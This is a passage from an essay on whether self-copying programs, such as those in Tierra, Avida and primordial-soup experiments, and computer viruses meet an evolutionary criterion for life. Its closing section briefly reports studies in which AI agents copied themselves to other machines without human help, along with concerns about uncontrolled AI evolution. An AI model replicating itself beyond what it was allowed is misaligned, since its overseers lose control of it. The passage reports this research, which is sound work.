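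The physicist Howard Pattee, who studied the role of symbols in living things, makes a different criticism of Langton's and Ray's work in *The Physics of Symbols* (2001). He calls their systems "physics-free models" and argues that they cannot explain what physically distinguishes living matter from lifeless matter, because they leave out the laws that govern both. He adds that von Neumann never expected his own theory of self-replication to explain why organisms are made of the molecules they are. This is a fair criticism of Tierra as an explanation of chemical life. But it does not show that Tierra's programs are lifeless, since a bacterium does not explain chemistry either and is still alive.

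### Storms and sums

Pattee's distinction between simulation and realization is more directly relevant. In a 1989 passage quoted by Rocha, Pattee says that a simulation symbolically stands for something else, while a realization is a material thing that performs the function. How accurate something is as a simulation has no necessary connection with how well it works as a realization. For example, a flight simulator can reproduce every movement of an airliner without leaving the ground. A paper dart flies even though it looks little like an airliner.

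Commentators disagree about whether Pattee thought a program could be a realization of life. Bedau lists him among those who ridicule the idea, while Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, quotes him asking why life should be restricted to non-symbolic environments. Rocha helps reconcile these readings by explaining that Pattee opposed counting simulations as alive merely because they look lifelike, but proposed that artificial organisms might be realizations of life if they evolved the ability to measure and classify their surroundings.

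The psychologist Stevan Harnad argues in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* that a virtual organism can no more be alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot. Yet a computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 really does find the sum. Silverman and Bullock (2004) similarly distinguish "artificial" meaning real but made by people, as in artificial light, from "artificial" meaning imitation, as in artificial lime flavouring.

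Langton conceded that Boids, the simulated birds in a well-known program, are nothing like birds, but he held that their flocking is as genuine as that of real birds. Rocha objects that this assumes a theory of flocking which the programmers designed the Boids to fit. A simpler objection is that birds in a flock are physically close together, whereas two Boids are close only in that the numbers representing their positions are similar. The program may store those numbers far apart in memory. If flocking requires physical closeness, the Boids only represent flocking.

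Copying a program in a computer's memory is real copying, just as adding numbers on a computer is real addition. Two imaginary programs show how this differs from only representing reproduction. The first models a growing colony of bacteria by storing the number of cells and doubling it at each step. After ten steps the number has gone from 1 to 1,024, but the memory still contains one number. The second starts with one self-copying program, and each copy makes another at every step. After ten steps the memory contains 1,024 copies of the program.

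The same test applies to selection. If a variant in the second program copies itself faster because of its instructions, it comes to occupy more of the program's memory. The Price equation then describes a change in actual patterns, caused partly by the variant's structure. In the first program, a programmer could represent selection by raising one number and lowering another, but no population of patterns would have evolved.

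Adami measured an effect of this kind in a population of 400 initially identical strings of code, all subject to mutation. Diversity soon rose to the maximum when the strings could not copy themselves, but levelled off below it when they could, and sometimes fell when a faster-copying variant spread. These differences were in the contents of the memory and did not depend on what the strings were supposed to represent.

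Searle would deny that the bits exist independently of an observer. As Thompson presents the argument, computation means manipulating symbols, and symbols are defined by their form. But a physical state has a symbolic form only under a mapping that an observer supplies, so nothing in a machine's physics makes it a computer. If this is right, two stretches of memory might be copies of each other only because people choose to read them that way.

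Thompson replies with the example of the genetic code. In a cell, each group of three letters in a gene specifies an amino acid through physical interactions that need no observer. Computer memory seems similar. People choose which voltages to label 0 and 1, but if they swapped the labels, the same stretches of memory would still match. The circuits also treat voltages within a range alike, which affects which patterns they copy next. Thompson thinks his reply also counts against the idea that life could exist in a purely computational medium, since it grounds symbols in physical processes. The third premise is compatible with this, because it refers to patterns physically present in memory.

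Tierra complicates the question because its programs run on a virtual computer, which is software that imitates a machine. Ray chose this design partly for safety. On the real computer, he wrote, the programs would be "nothing more than data", as harmless as a word processor's text file. The copying is real even though the processor is simulated, just as a simulated calculator can find a real sum. The virtual computer's memory is a block of the real computer's memory, so each new copy occupies real storage.

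A single digital organism can therefore have some properties of life and only represent others. For example, a norn's glucose is only represented, while a Tierran program really produces offspring. Ray later adopted a similar position. In *Recognizing Life* (1995), he imagined a machine intelligent enough to join the debate about life as an equal. It would neither replicate nor evolve, yet he felt unable to deny that the process inside it was alive. He therefore proposed asking whether a system has any genuine property of life, and Ray (1996) suggested that it may not be appropriate to ask whether digital organisms are alive. His imagined machine shows at most that evolution is not necessary for life, whereas the argument for strong artificial life requires only that evolution be sufficient.

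### Which thing would be alive

Olson, a philosopher who studies what organisms are, asks which object in or around the computer is supposed to be alive and considers four answers.

If the organism is an abstract pattern of information, like the program that a company copyrights, then it has no location and never changes. Altering one copy leaves the program unchanged, whereas organisms grow and die. Olson compares calling a program alive to saying that the species *Elephas maximus*, rather than any individual elephant, is a living thing.

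An artificial organism might instead be an electrical process. Olson objects that an elephant's metabolism is also a process, and at least as complex. If such processes were alive, the elephant and its metabolism would be two separate living things.

Some researchers suggest that the organism lives in a virtual world with its own laws of nature. Olson replies that J. R. R. Tolkien did not create a planet of hobbits by describing one. A program describes its world in far more detail than a novel does, but more detail does not make the described world exist.

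The remaining answer is that the organism is a material object made of metal and silicon inside the computer. Metabolism unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and a complex enough electronic process might likewise unite parts of a chip into a living body. That body would die when the program stopped. Olson finds this view strange but considers it the most defensible.

For a self-copying program, this object is the stretch of memory in the relevant physical state, for as long as it stays in that state. Steinhart similarly argues in *The Existence of Software* that software objects are physical and have locations. Oddly, this means a program can move only if the computer writes it somewhere else and erases the original, which replaces all its matter at once, whereas an elephant replaces its matter gradually. The difference is unimportant to the evolutionary criterion, which depends on how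 many copies there are and what they inherit. It matters much more to a criterion based on self-maintenance, because the program did not make its memory cells and cannot repair them.

### The claim that life is computation

Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further than Langton and suggests that life is a form of computation. He starts from von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which reads coded instructions and copies them. Cells do the same with DNA, so he considers DNA "literally" a program. He describes each of the roughly 300 quintillion ribosomes in the human body as a tiny, somewhat unpredictable computer. He also cites the computer science result that any general-purpose computer can emulate any other, however different its parts, so if life is computation, it should not matter what carries it out.

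The first step is plausible for cells but too broad as a claim about all reproduction. Von Neumann showed that a machine can reproduce by reading and copying a description, but he did not show that everything that reproduces must do so. Schulman's DNA ribbons copied their sequences without using them as instructions for building anything. Counting that copying as computation would make the word cover so much chemistry that the thesis would have little content.

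Von Neumann's work supports, at most, the claim that living things perform a particular kind of computation, one that produces further copies of whatever performs it. Life would not be the same thing as computation even if all reproduction needed computation. Reproduction also needs energy and a supply of parts, but that does not make life the same thing as energy. Computation is also not enough for life, because a payroll program computes and is not alive. Cotler and colleagues' cellular automaton can carry out any computation, yet no active pattern in it can keep multiplying.

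The argument from emulation has a similar limit. One computer can reproduce another's calculations, but not its weight or the heat it gives off. An emulated cell would therefore be alive only if everything essential to life could be reproduced by calculation. This is true of copying and selection, but not of building a body out of food.

The 1994 emulation of von Neumann's machine produced a second copy of the machine's pattern in a real computer's memory, although Agüera y Arcas says that nobody has physically built the machine. The reproduction was genuine in that sense, but without copying errors it could not lead to evolution.

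## Programs that copy themselves and mutate in the laboratory

Since 1953, researchers have run populations of programs that make copying errors. Each system needs a first replicator, a copying operation, a source of mutations and some form of selection. The systems differ in which of these four the experimenters built in.

### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the 1953 experiments on an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his world as a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. At each step, a number puts a copy of itself as many cells away as its value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if negative. If the copy lands where another number stood one step earlier, the original makes a second copy,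 at a distance set by that other number. When two numbers arrive in the same cell, a collision rule deletes both or replaces them with a new number, such as their sum, and these collisions supply the mutations.

A single number can pass on very little information. But numbers formed groups whose members helped copy one another, and these groups spread as units. If each number has two possible states, a group of ten has 1,024 variants, and longer groups have far more. Barricelli concluded that copying and mutation alone could not start an evolutionary process, and that simple replicators first had to combine. He also found parasitic groups, which multiplied only beside a host, and groups that repaired themselves after damage.

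In this world, the rules of the grid copy the numbers, so no number can lose the ability to copy itself or acquire a better way of doing it.

### Tierra

In Ray's Tierra, the copying instructions are part of the organism. Ray wrote the first replicator himself, a program of 80 instructions that he called the ancestor. It reproduces as follows:

1. It searches memory for the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to find its length.
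2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the daughter program a virtual processor of its own, and then returns to step 2.

Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions that tolerates such changes better. A Tierran program finds a piece of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address, much as molecules bind to each other by shape.

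Tierra introduced mutations by flipping bits, typically one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and another for every 10,000 executed, and by occasionally executing an instruction slightly wrongly. Selection came from limited memory, which held 60,000 instructions. Once it was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper removed programs, mostly old ones and those that caused errors. Ray gave the programs no goal, but he chose how processor time depended on program size, which could favour small or large programs.

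Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one to a single mutation that made the marker in front of the ancestor's copying routine identical to the marker at the end of the program. The altered program therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced a daughter without the copying routine. The daughter could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs execute code in each other's memory, though not write there, so it could reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine.

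Some programs of 79 instructions then became resistant to the parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite got around their resistance. Next, hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over its processor and used it from then on to copy itself. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved in this population that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Later, cheats of 27 instructions got between these cooperators and captured their processors.

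Tierra's programs thus behaved much as expected of a population classed with bacteria and viruses. They produced parasites, and they lost code when shorter programs copied themselves faster. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*.

Too much mutation could kill a community of programs. Two communities died out after their programs had grown from about 80 instructions to between 700 and 1,400 while the mutation rate stayed the same. At Ray's usual rates, copying a program introduces an average of 0.03 to 0.08 errors if it has 80 instructions and 0.6 to 1.4 if it has 1,400. Ray suspected that the long genomes had "melted", which would be consistent with the error threshold. A third community died when he raised the mutation rate.

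Parasites also helped preserve diversity, an effect familiar to ecologists. Ray turned mutation off and put 20 sizes of self-copying program together. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions.

Ray wrote the rules that made parasitism possible, but the parasites themselves evolved. He reports that once a community was complex enough, it could evolve without the random bit flips Tierra supplied, because parasites copied so sloppily that they moved pieces of code from one program to another.

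### Avida

Avida is a later system inspired by Tierra. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how a complicated ability evolves. They began each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor 50 instructions long. Efficient copying required 15 of these instructions, and the other 35 did nothing. Avida miscopied 2.5 instructions in every thousand and sometimes inserted or deleted one, so the ancestor's offspring averaged 0.225 mutations each. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, which kept the population from growing.

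The experimenters also made a program run faster if it correctly performed any of nine logical operations on input strings of bits. The speedup ranged from a factor of 2 for the easiest operation to 32 for the hardest, EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's programs have only one logical instruction, "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Performing EQU takes at least five nands, plus instructions to move the data.

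The ancestor could perform none of the nine operations. After about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, EQU appeared 111 mutational steps after the ancestor and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Twenty-two of those 35 instructions were also needed for simpler operations. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed one of the simpler operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step was necessary.

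They then rewarded only EQU, and none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations tried about 21.5 million variants on average, compared with 12.2 million when simpler operations were also rewarded. Withholding the reward for just one or two simpler operations made much less difference, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, so its evolution depended on rewards for some simpler operations but not for any particular one.

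Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the intermediate steps. They answered that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features evolve in just this way, through simpler ones that are already useful. This is a good answer about complexity, but Avida still has two kinds of selection. Faster copying would have been an advantage without any reward, whereas performing logic operations helped a program only because the experimenters had chosen to reward it.

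### A soup with no ancestor

Tierra and Avida both start with a replicator that someone wrote, but replicators can also arise by chance. Cotler and colleagues mention that John Koza found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search and then evolved them further. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with random bytes and let programs rewrite one another.

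Their main experiments used BFF, a variant of a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are BFF instructions. These move two pointers along a string of bytes, add or subtract 1, copy a single byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code, but none of them copies a whole program.

The experiment has five steps:

1. The computer creates 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes.
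2. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the string as one program, up to a fixed limit. Instructions and data share the same string, so the code can overwrite any part of either half.
4. It cuts the string in two and returns both halves to the population.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for thousands of rounds.

Most early pairings change a few bytes with no lasting effect. Eventually one program may happen to contain a loop that copies the program's bytes over its partner's. Both programs can then overwrite other partners in later rounds. One observed replicator copied itself backwards, but the copy was identical because the code was a palindrome.

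Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole population, since many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. Evolution continued after a takeover. In one run they followed closely, a new family of replicators later replaced the first.

These runs included a low rate of random mutation, but replicators took over about as often without it. When the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so that no new randomness entered after the start, replicators took over in about half the runs. Variation can therefore come from programs partly overwriting one another, and the evolutionary criterion does not require mutations to have an outside source.

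Not every language produced replicators. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, and the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it took 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but billions of executions produced no replicators in either version. When they added a hand-written replicator, it often took over quickly, so replication could persist in these languages once it had started. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator is an important part of the explanation for why none arose.

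### How easily chance finds a replicator

The 2024 paper concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves, rather than from random starting bytes or random mutation. It cited as evidence that only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. But counting takeovers could miss replicators that appeared and then vanished. When the researchers planted a working replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

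Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the original researchers, built a detector for individual replicators in *BFF*. It runs a program beside random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and continues for five generations. It does this in several parallel chains, and a program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes stay consistent across them. The team then measured how many programs each method had to test, on average, before finding a replicator.

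| Method | Programs tested |
| --- | --- |
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between the two halves of the joined string, so a copying loop can start with its pointers correctly spaced. With this adjustment, random sampling needs about one fifty-third as many programs as the soup. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which is close to the ratio for the soup's 2.5 million interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

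The comparison slightly favours sampling because the best distributions use knowledge of the language that the soup did not start with. The soup is about six times as efficient as sampling without that knowledge. But sampling that tosses a coin to decide whether each byte will be an instruction needs very little knowledge, and it is 11 times as efficient as the soup. Interaction is therefore not an especially powerful way to discover replicators.

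Combining pieces of code through interactions is, however, necessary for a takeover. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that combined pieces of code beyond a set degree of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they did not take over the soup. Random sampling cannot produce a takeover because it makes each program independently, so a replicator has nothing to overwrite.

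The correction changes the explanation of how the first replicator arises, but not the finding that replicators can spread without imposed mutation. The spread matters more for the evolutionary criterion, because a single replicator that leaves no copies is not a population that can evolve.

### Replicators with arithmetic to do

The 2024 soup had no tasks like Avida's. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues added such tasks without supplying a replicator. Each program was 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a real processor, which they emulated in software. They divided 524,288 programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a different polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n.

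In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of getting a new random byte. The system tested programs on three values of n before letting them interact. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting with its partner. One that passed had a chance of up to 100%, reduced slightly if its calculation took many steps. In an interaction, the system joined two programs, ran them and cut them apart, as in the 2024 soup. Passing the test therefore gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but it still had to do the copying.

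Two kinds of replicator dominated in succession:

- **Load–Push replicators** came first. They consist of pairs of instructions, each of which writes two bytes into the partner's memory. Without a loop, a program needs a long chain of these pairs to copy itself, and the chain fills all 32 bytes.
- **LDIR replicators** replaced them. LDIR is a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A replicator built around it can work with as few as four bytes, leaving the other 28 free for arithmetic.

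The number of solved tasks fell as Load–Push replicators spread, because they overwrote programs that could calculate but not copy themselves. It rose again once LDIR replicators took over. LDIR replicators also took over in runs without tasks, because they survive mutation better, but tasks made the takeover considerably faster. More frequent interactions don't explain the difference, since all paired programs were free to interact in the runs without tasks.

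The researchers then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. A third kind of replicator evolved, which looped an instruction that copies one byte. It consistently took over in runs with tasks, but in runs without them the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

When the grids were completely separate, no population got beyond first-degree polynomials such as 2n. Results were much better when 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, because programs that had solved an easier task could then spread to a grid with a harder one. As in Avida, success at a difficult task depended on useful intermediate steps.

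Some programs also adapted to the testing procedure. One of the processor's registers held the value of n during a test but was always zero during an interaction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to use this difference as an unintended signal, stopping early when the register was not zero. This reduced the penalty for long calculations without interrupting their copying.

In a control experiment, Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system, which freed all 32 bytes for arithmetic. These populations solved more of the hard tasks than those that had to evolve their own copying. However, the populations that evolved copying reached the same solutions by more varied routes.

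### Whether these programs meet the criterion

| System | First replicator | Copying operation | Source of mutations | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barricelli | Any number on the grid | A rule of the grid | Collision rules | Competition for cells |
| Tierra | Ray's ancestor | A loop in the program | Tierra's random errors, and later sloppy parasites | Competition for memory and processor time |
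| Avida | A hand-written ancestor | A loop in the program | Avida's copying errors | Copying speed and rewards for logic |
| 2024 soup | Arises from random bytes | A loop that arises in the program | Overwriting, with or without random changes | Programs overwrite one another |
| Z80 soup | Arises from random bytes | Processor instructions that the programs come to use | Random changes and overwriting | Overwriting, with more chances for programs that pass a test |

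The table does not distinguish who made the first replicator from whether its way of copying can evolve. Who made it has no bearing on the evolutionary criterion. The bacterium made by Venter's team was alive even though the team supplied its genome. Whether the copying method can evolve matters more, because a population with a fixed method always depends on machinery that selection cannot change. Tierra's ancestor was written by hand, but mutation and selection could change its copying routine, and they removed it in the parasites. The rule that copied Barricelli's numbers could never change, even though the numbers themselves arose without design.

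All five systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but the stricter requirement of unlimited heredity excludes some of the simplest replicators. In one language from the 2024 experiments, a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, but its heredity is limited because a byte has only 256 possible values. Programs that copied all 64 of their bytes soon evolved from it, and each has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible versions. Avida's 50-instruction ancestor has about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible variants of the same length.

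As with viruses, the structure of these programs determines what their copies are like and how many there are. Joyce's stricter requirement, that the copying machinery must evolve too, is harder to apply because a processor cannot evolve with the programs.

But the processor is less specialized than Spiegelman's enzyme. The enzyme's function is to copy RNA, while a processor executes any program and copies only if the program contains instructions to do so. In Tierra and the BFF soup, the processor therefore resembles the laws of chemistry more than it resembles an enzyme. The LDIR replicator is a weaker case because its four working bytes use a copying operation already built into the processor, much as Spiegelman's RNA relied on a ready-made enzyme. It would probably fail Joyce's requirement, which Tierra's ancestor passes.

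Without Joyce's requirement, the LDIR replicator meets the criterion for life. Its other 28 bytes can vary, its copies inherit the changes, and some of the changes affect how often it reproduces. Many people will find it absurd to call something with four working bytes alive. They can exclude it by adopting Joyce's requirement or adding self-maintenance to the criterion, but it would be unreasonable to deny that evolution occurred.

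### Whether the evolution continues

Life on Earth has produced new forms for billions of years, but digital evolution usually begins well and then slows down. Standish, in *OPEN-ENDED ARTIFICIAL EVOLUTION* (2002), examined a Tierra run of six billion instructions. He measured a program's complexity by estimating how many of its instructions could not change without altering its behaviour towards other programs. Programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but they did not become more complex. The ancestor had 62 instructions that could not change, while a 397-instruction program that appeared about halfway through the run had only 28.

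However, a population that seems to have stopped evolving may be in a long interval between improvements. In 50 Tierra runs, Adami measured 512 intervals between sudden improvements in fitness. Short intervals were more common than long ones, but there was no typical length, and he attributed the upper limit to the finite length of the runs. Standish also acknowledged that six billion instructions is not an especially long run.

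Researchers have tried to replace such impressions with a test. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, sorted evolving systems into three classes by whether their adaptive activity is absent, limited or unlimited. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, describe a recent version of the test. Each gene gets a point for every time step it is present. Some genes persist by luck, so the test also uses a "shadow" population, which has the same number of births and deaths as the real one, but they affect genes at random. Subtracting the shadow's points leaves the persistence due to adaptation. To pass, a system must keep accumulating these adjusted points without limit and keep producing new genes that persist because they are useful.

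The researchers applied the test to a simulation of creatures that eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. The raw score kept growing in 8 of 20 runs, but no run passed once they subtracted the shadow's points. They counted genes, and they point out that counting individuals or species might give a different result. They also judged by eye whether the curves were still rising.

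At least one artificial system, a program called Geb, has passed the test. Channon (2006) reports that it was the first to do so. He then looked for faults in the test and revised the way it corrects for luck, and Geb passed again. Even so, de Pinho and Sinapayen think that no artificial system has matched the open-endedness of life on Earth. A system can also keep producing new successful variants of much the same kinds. *Creativity in Evolution* notes that the innovations in systems such as Tierra are generally fairly restricted.

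Stalling is a problem for Ray because his definition of life, like that of Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues, requires open-ended evolution. But evolution can stall either because the replicator has run out of useful variants, as Joyce's RNA enzymes did when the chemists supplied only a few versions of each gene, or because the environment offers nothing more to gain. Only the first is a defect in the replicator. If bacteria in an unchanging flask ran out of improvements, nobody would conclude that they had never been alive.

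Experimenters can change the environment to test whether programs stalled because they lacked the capacity to evolve further or lacked the opportunity. Standish thought that Tierra and Avida stalled because their programs quickly exhausted the possibilities of a simple world, and noted that Avida's programs became more complex when researchers gave them tasks. This suggests that the programs could still evolve but had lacked opportunities. The Z80 programs face a different limit, since 32 bytes can hold only a small amount of arithmetic, however many versions of those bytes exist. If life requires open-ended evolution, a stall caused by this limit counts against the programs, but allowing longer programs might end it.

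## Computer viruses and AI agents that copy themselves

The programs in Tierra and Avida ran in memory that researchers had set aside for them. Computer viruses spread outside the laboratory, on machines whose owners don't want them there. A virus is a piece of code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long in the early 1990s, that inserts a copy of itself into other programs and runs when they run. Its success depends on how well it spreads, since no experimenter rewards it.

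### Viruses and a list of the properties of life

Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, listed eight properties they associated with life and compared computer viruses with them. They admitted the list was "far from adequate" as a definition. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, went through the same properties and added growth, which Farmer and Belin had left out because rust and rubbish dumps also grow.

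| Property | Farmer and Belin on computer viruses | Spafford on computer viruses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pattern in space and time | Yes | Nearly, if computer memory counts as space |
| Self-reproduction | Yes | Yes, but the computer does the copying |
| A stored description of itself | Yes | Yes, the clearest match |
| Metabolism | Uses the computer's | No |
| Interaction with its environment | Yes | Yes |
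| Parts that depend on one another | Yes | Yes, but a virus still works after reassembly |
| Stability | Against electrical noise, but not usually against changes to its code | Yes, on many kinds of machine |
| Ability to evolve | Mainly through human programmers | No |
| Growth | Not on their list | Yes, in numbers |

Farmer and Belin concluded that computer viruses were "not fully alive". They considered life a matter of degree, and expected that someone would eventually create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve. Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive, and that no improvement could make them alive without a drastic change in the definition of life.

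Some of Spafford's reservations about calling computer viruses alive would also exclude biological viruses. He compares a computer virus to the blueprints of a Xerox machine, which cannot build or copy anything themselves. But a biological virus also depends on its host to copy it. Spafford says that a computer uses the same energy whether it runs a virus, a game or nothing. This was roughly true of computers at the time, but biological virus particles have no metabolism of their own either.

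His point about reassembly has the same weakness. He says that an organism, unlike a computer virus, would not come back to life if someone took it apart and put it together again. In 1955, however, Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams separated tobacco mosaic virus into protein and RNA, then recombined them into infectious particles.

Under the evolutionary criterion, the most important objection to counting computer viruses as alive is that programmers made all the changes to them, whereas the parasites in Tierra evolved. Some computer viruses do behave rather like animals. DenZuk seeks out and overwrites another virus, Brain, and other viruses mark the files they infect so that copies of the same virus won't infect them again. But people wrote these abilities into the code.

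### Koh and Ling's case for living viruses

Koh and Ling reach the opposite conclusion, and consider some computer viruses more alive than biological ones. Boot viruses, such as Brain and Michelangelo, infect the code that loads the operating system when a computer starts, so they can load themselves into memory without anyone opening an infected program. Koh and Ling regard only these viruses as true self-reproducers and consider them as alive as bacteria. They rate other computer viruses as at least as alive as biological viruses.

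This ranking is hard to defend because a boot virus runs earlier than other computer viruses but does no more of its own copying. The computer's built-in software has to start it, and the processor carries out every instruction. No computer virus makes its own processor the way a bacterium makes its own ribosomes. Koh and Ling's more modest alternative is that all computer viruses are as alive as biological viruses, since they all need a processor. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't settle whether computer viruses evolve.

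Koh and Ling also cite Spafford as arguing that computer viruses are alive and have a metabolism. But in his 1994 paper, at least, he considers the argument for metabolism and rejects it in the next paragraph.

The computer viruses Simile and Zmist, which rewrite their own code, have been cited as evidence of mutation. But rewriting counts as mutation under the criterion for life only if later copies inherit the changes.

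### Copying, disguise and inherited change

The simplest viruses make exact copies of themselves, so antivirus software could detect them by scanning files for a sequence of bytes from each known virus. Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, whose code looks different in each copy but does the same thing. For instance, a virus can encrypt itself with a new random key each time it copies itself.

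Disguise of this kind can produce variation and differences in fitness without evolution. Suppose a scanner recognises half of a virus's possible disguises. The copies with the other disguises survive and leave more offspring. But each offspring gets a new disguise at random, so the scanner still recognises half of every generation. In the Price equation, the transmission term cancels the selection term.

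In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011), Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami call changes that only disguise a virus "cryptic variation" and distinguish them from changes in what the virus does. They report that even the most sophisticated self-rewriting viruses keep the same function. Koh and Ling's examples of mutation are therefore probably examples of disguise.

Iliopoulos and his colleagues go further and argue that without changes in function, viruses cannot differ in reproductive success, because a defence that recognises a virus by its behaviour will stop every disguised copy. This is true of that defence, but it doesn't show that appearance never matters. Peppered moths in industrial England evolved darker wings because the colour was inherited and hid them from birds on sooty trees. Under the evolutionary criterion, a change matters if it is inherited and affects how well later copies spread,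 even if it affects only appearance.

### Accidental mutations in real viruses

A few computer viruses have mutated by accident. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a corrupted version of CIH, a Windows virus. The corruption affected an inessential part of the code, so the virus could still copy itself, but most scanners no longer recognised it. Its copies could inherit this advantage, even though it came entirely from the virus's appearance.

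A bug in Microsoft Word produced many more mutations. Macro viruses are written in the language of macros, the small programs that a document can contain, and Word randomly corrupted them into thousands of variants. Word often skipped the damaged lines because the viruses included instructions for handling errors, so a variant could survive as long as its copying command was intact.

Viruses can also combine. Macro viruses that infected the same document sometimes merged their code. A virus called Pinfi infected worms, which are programs that spread across networks on their own. Security software sometimes failed to recognise the infected worms, which helped both programs survive. Spafford had earlier reported that two strains of a Macintosh virus could produce infections unlike either "parent", although these offspring usually could not reproduce.

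These accidents are good evidence that computer viruses can pass on changes that nobody designed, and that some of these changes help them avoid detection. But Iliopoulos and colleagues give no figures for how far the variants spread compared with the originals. They also don't describe a lineage in which one useful accident built on another, as happened repeatedly in Avida.

Mutations in ordinary machine code are rarely useful. A 1,000-byte virus has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible versions of the same length, more than enough for unlimited heredity, but almost none of them work. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, code for standard PC processors tolerates only a fraction of a percent of mutations, while evolution works best when 10 to 40% are harmless. So although viruses copy themselves accurately, their fitness landscape is extremely rugged.

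Macro viruses are better candidates for evolution than boot viruses because Word tolerated many of their errors. This reverses Koh and Ling's ranking, since macro viruses depend on even more software.

People have made nearly all known changes in malware (harmful software). Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had designed all the new viruses. A few programmers had tried to write viruses that would evolve new functions, but failed.

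Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares the history of malware to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another. Smith attributes the changes in malware to competition, antivirus software and changes in the wider environment. The comparison is apt, but succession does not require evolution. Trees that take over an abandoned field grow from seeds that came from elsewhere rather than evolving from the grass, and new kinds of malware similarly come from programmers.

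A programmer's edit to a virus can still count as a mutation, even though it is designed, if later copies inherit it. Farmer and Belin note that computer viruses fall into a family tree with well-defined lineages. But if a programmer studies an antivirus scanner and writes code to evade it, the adaptation comes mostly from the programmer's skill rather than from selection.

Computer viruses therefore sometimes meet Lewontin's conditions, but only as a marginal case. The accidents in CIH and Word fall well short of showing that a computer virus can keep adapting without programmers, as HIV adapts to drugs. This lack of evidence is a better reason to doubt that computer viruses meet the evolutionary criterion than their lack of metabolism is.

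### AI agents that make exact copies

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions on a computer. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) report tests in which some agents copied themselves without human help, including to other machines. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from spreading to household devices on their own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

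Such copying is reproduction, but it need not lead to evolution. Each copy in the 2026 test received the model's complete weights, the numbers set by training that its behaviour depends on. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model cannot evolve if it copies its weights exactly, because the copies have no heritable differences. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) fear that AI could evolve beyond human control, but they likewise say in *Reply to Boudry* that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They do think it could make such evolution possible.

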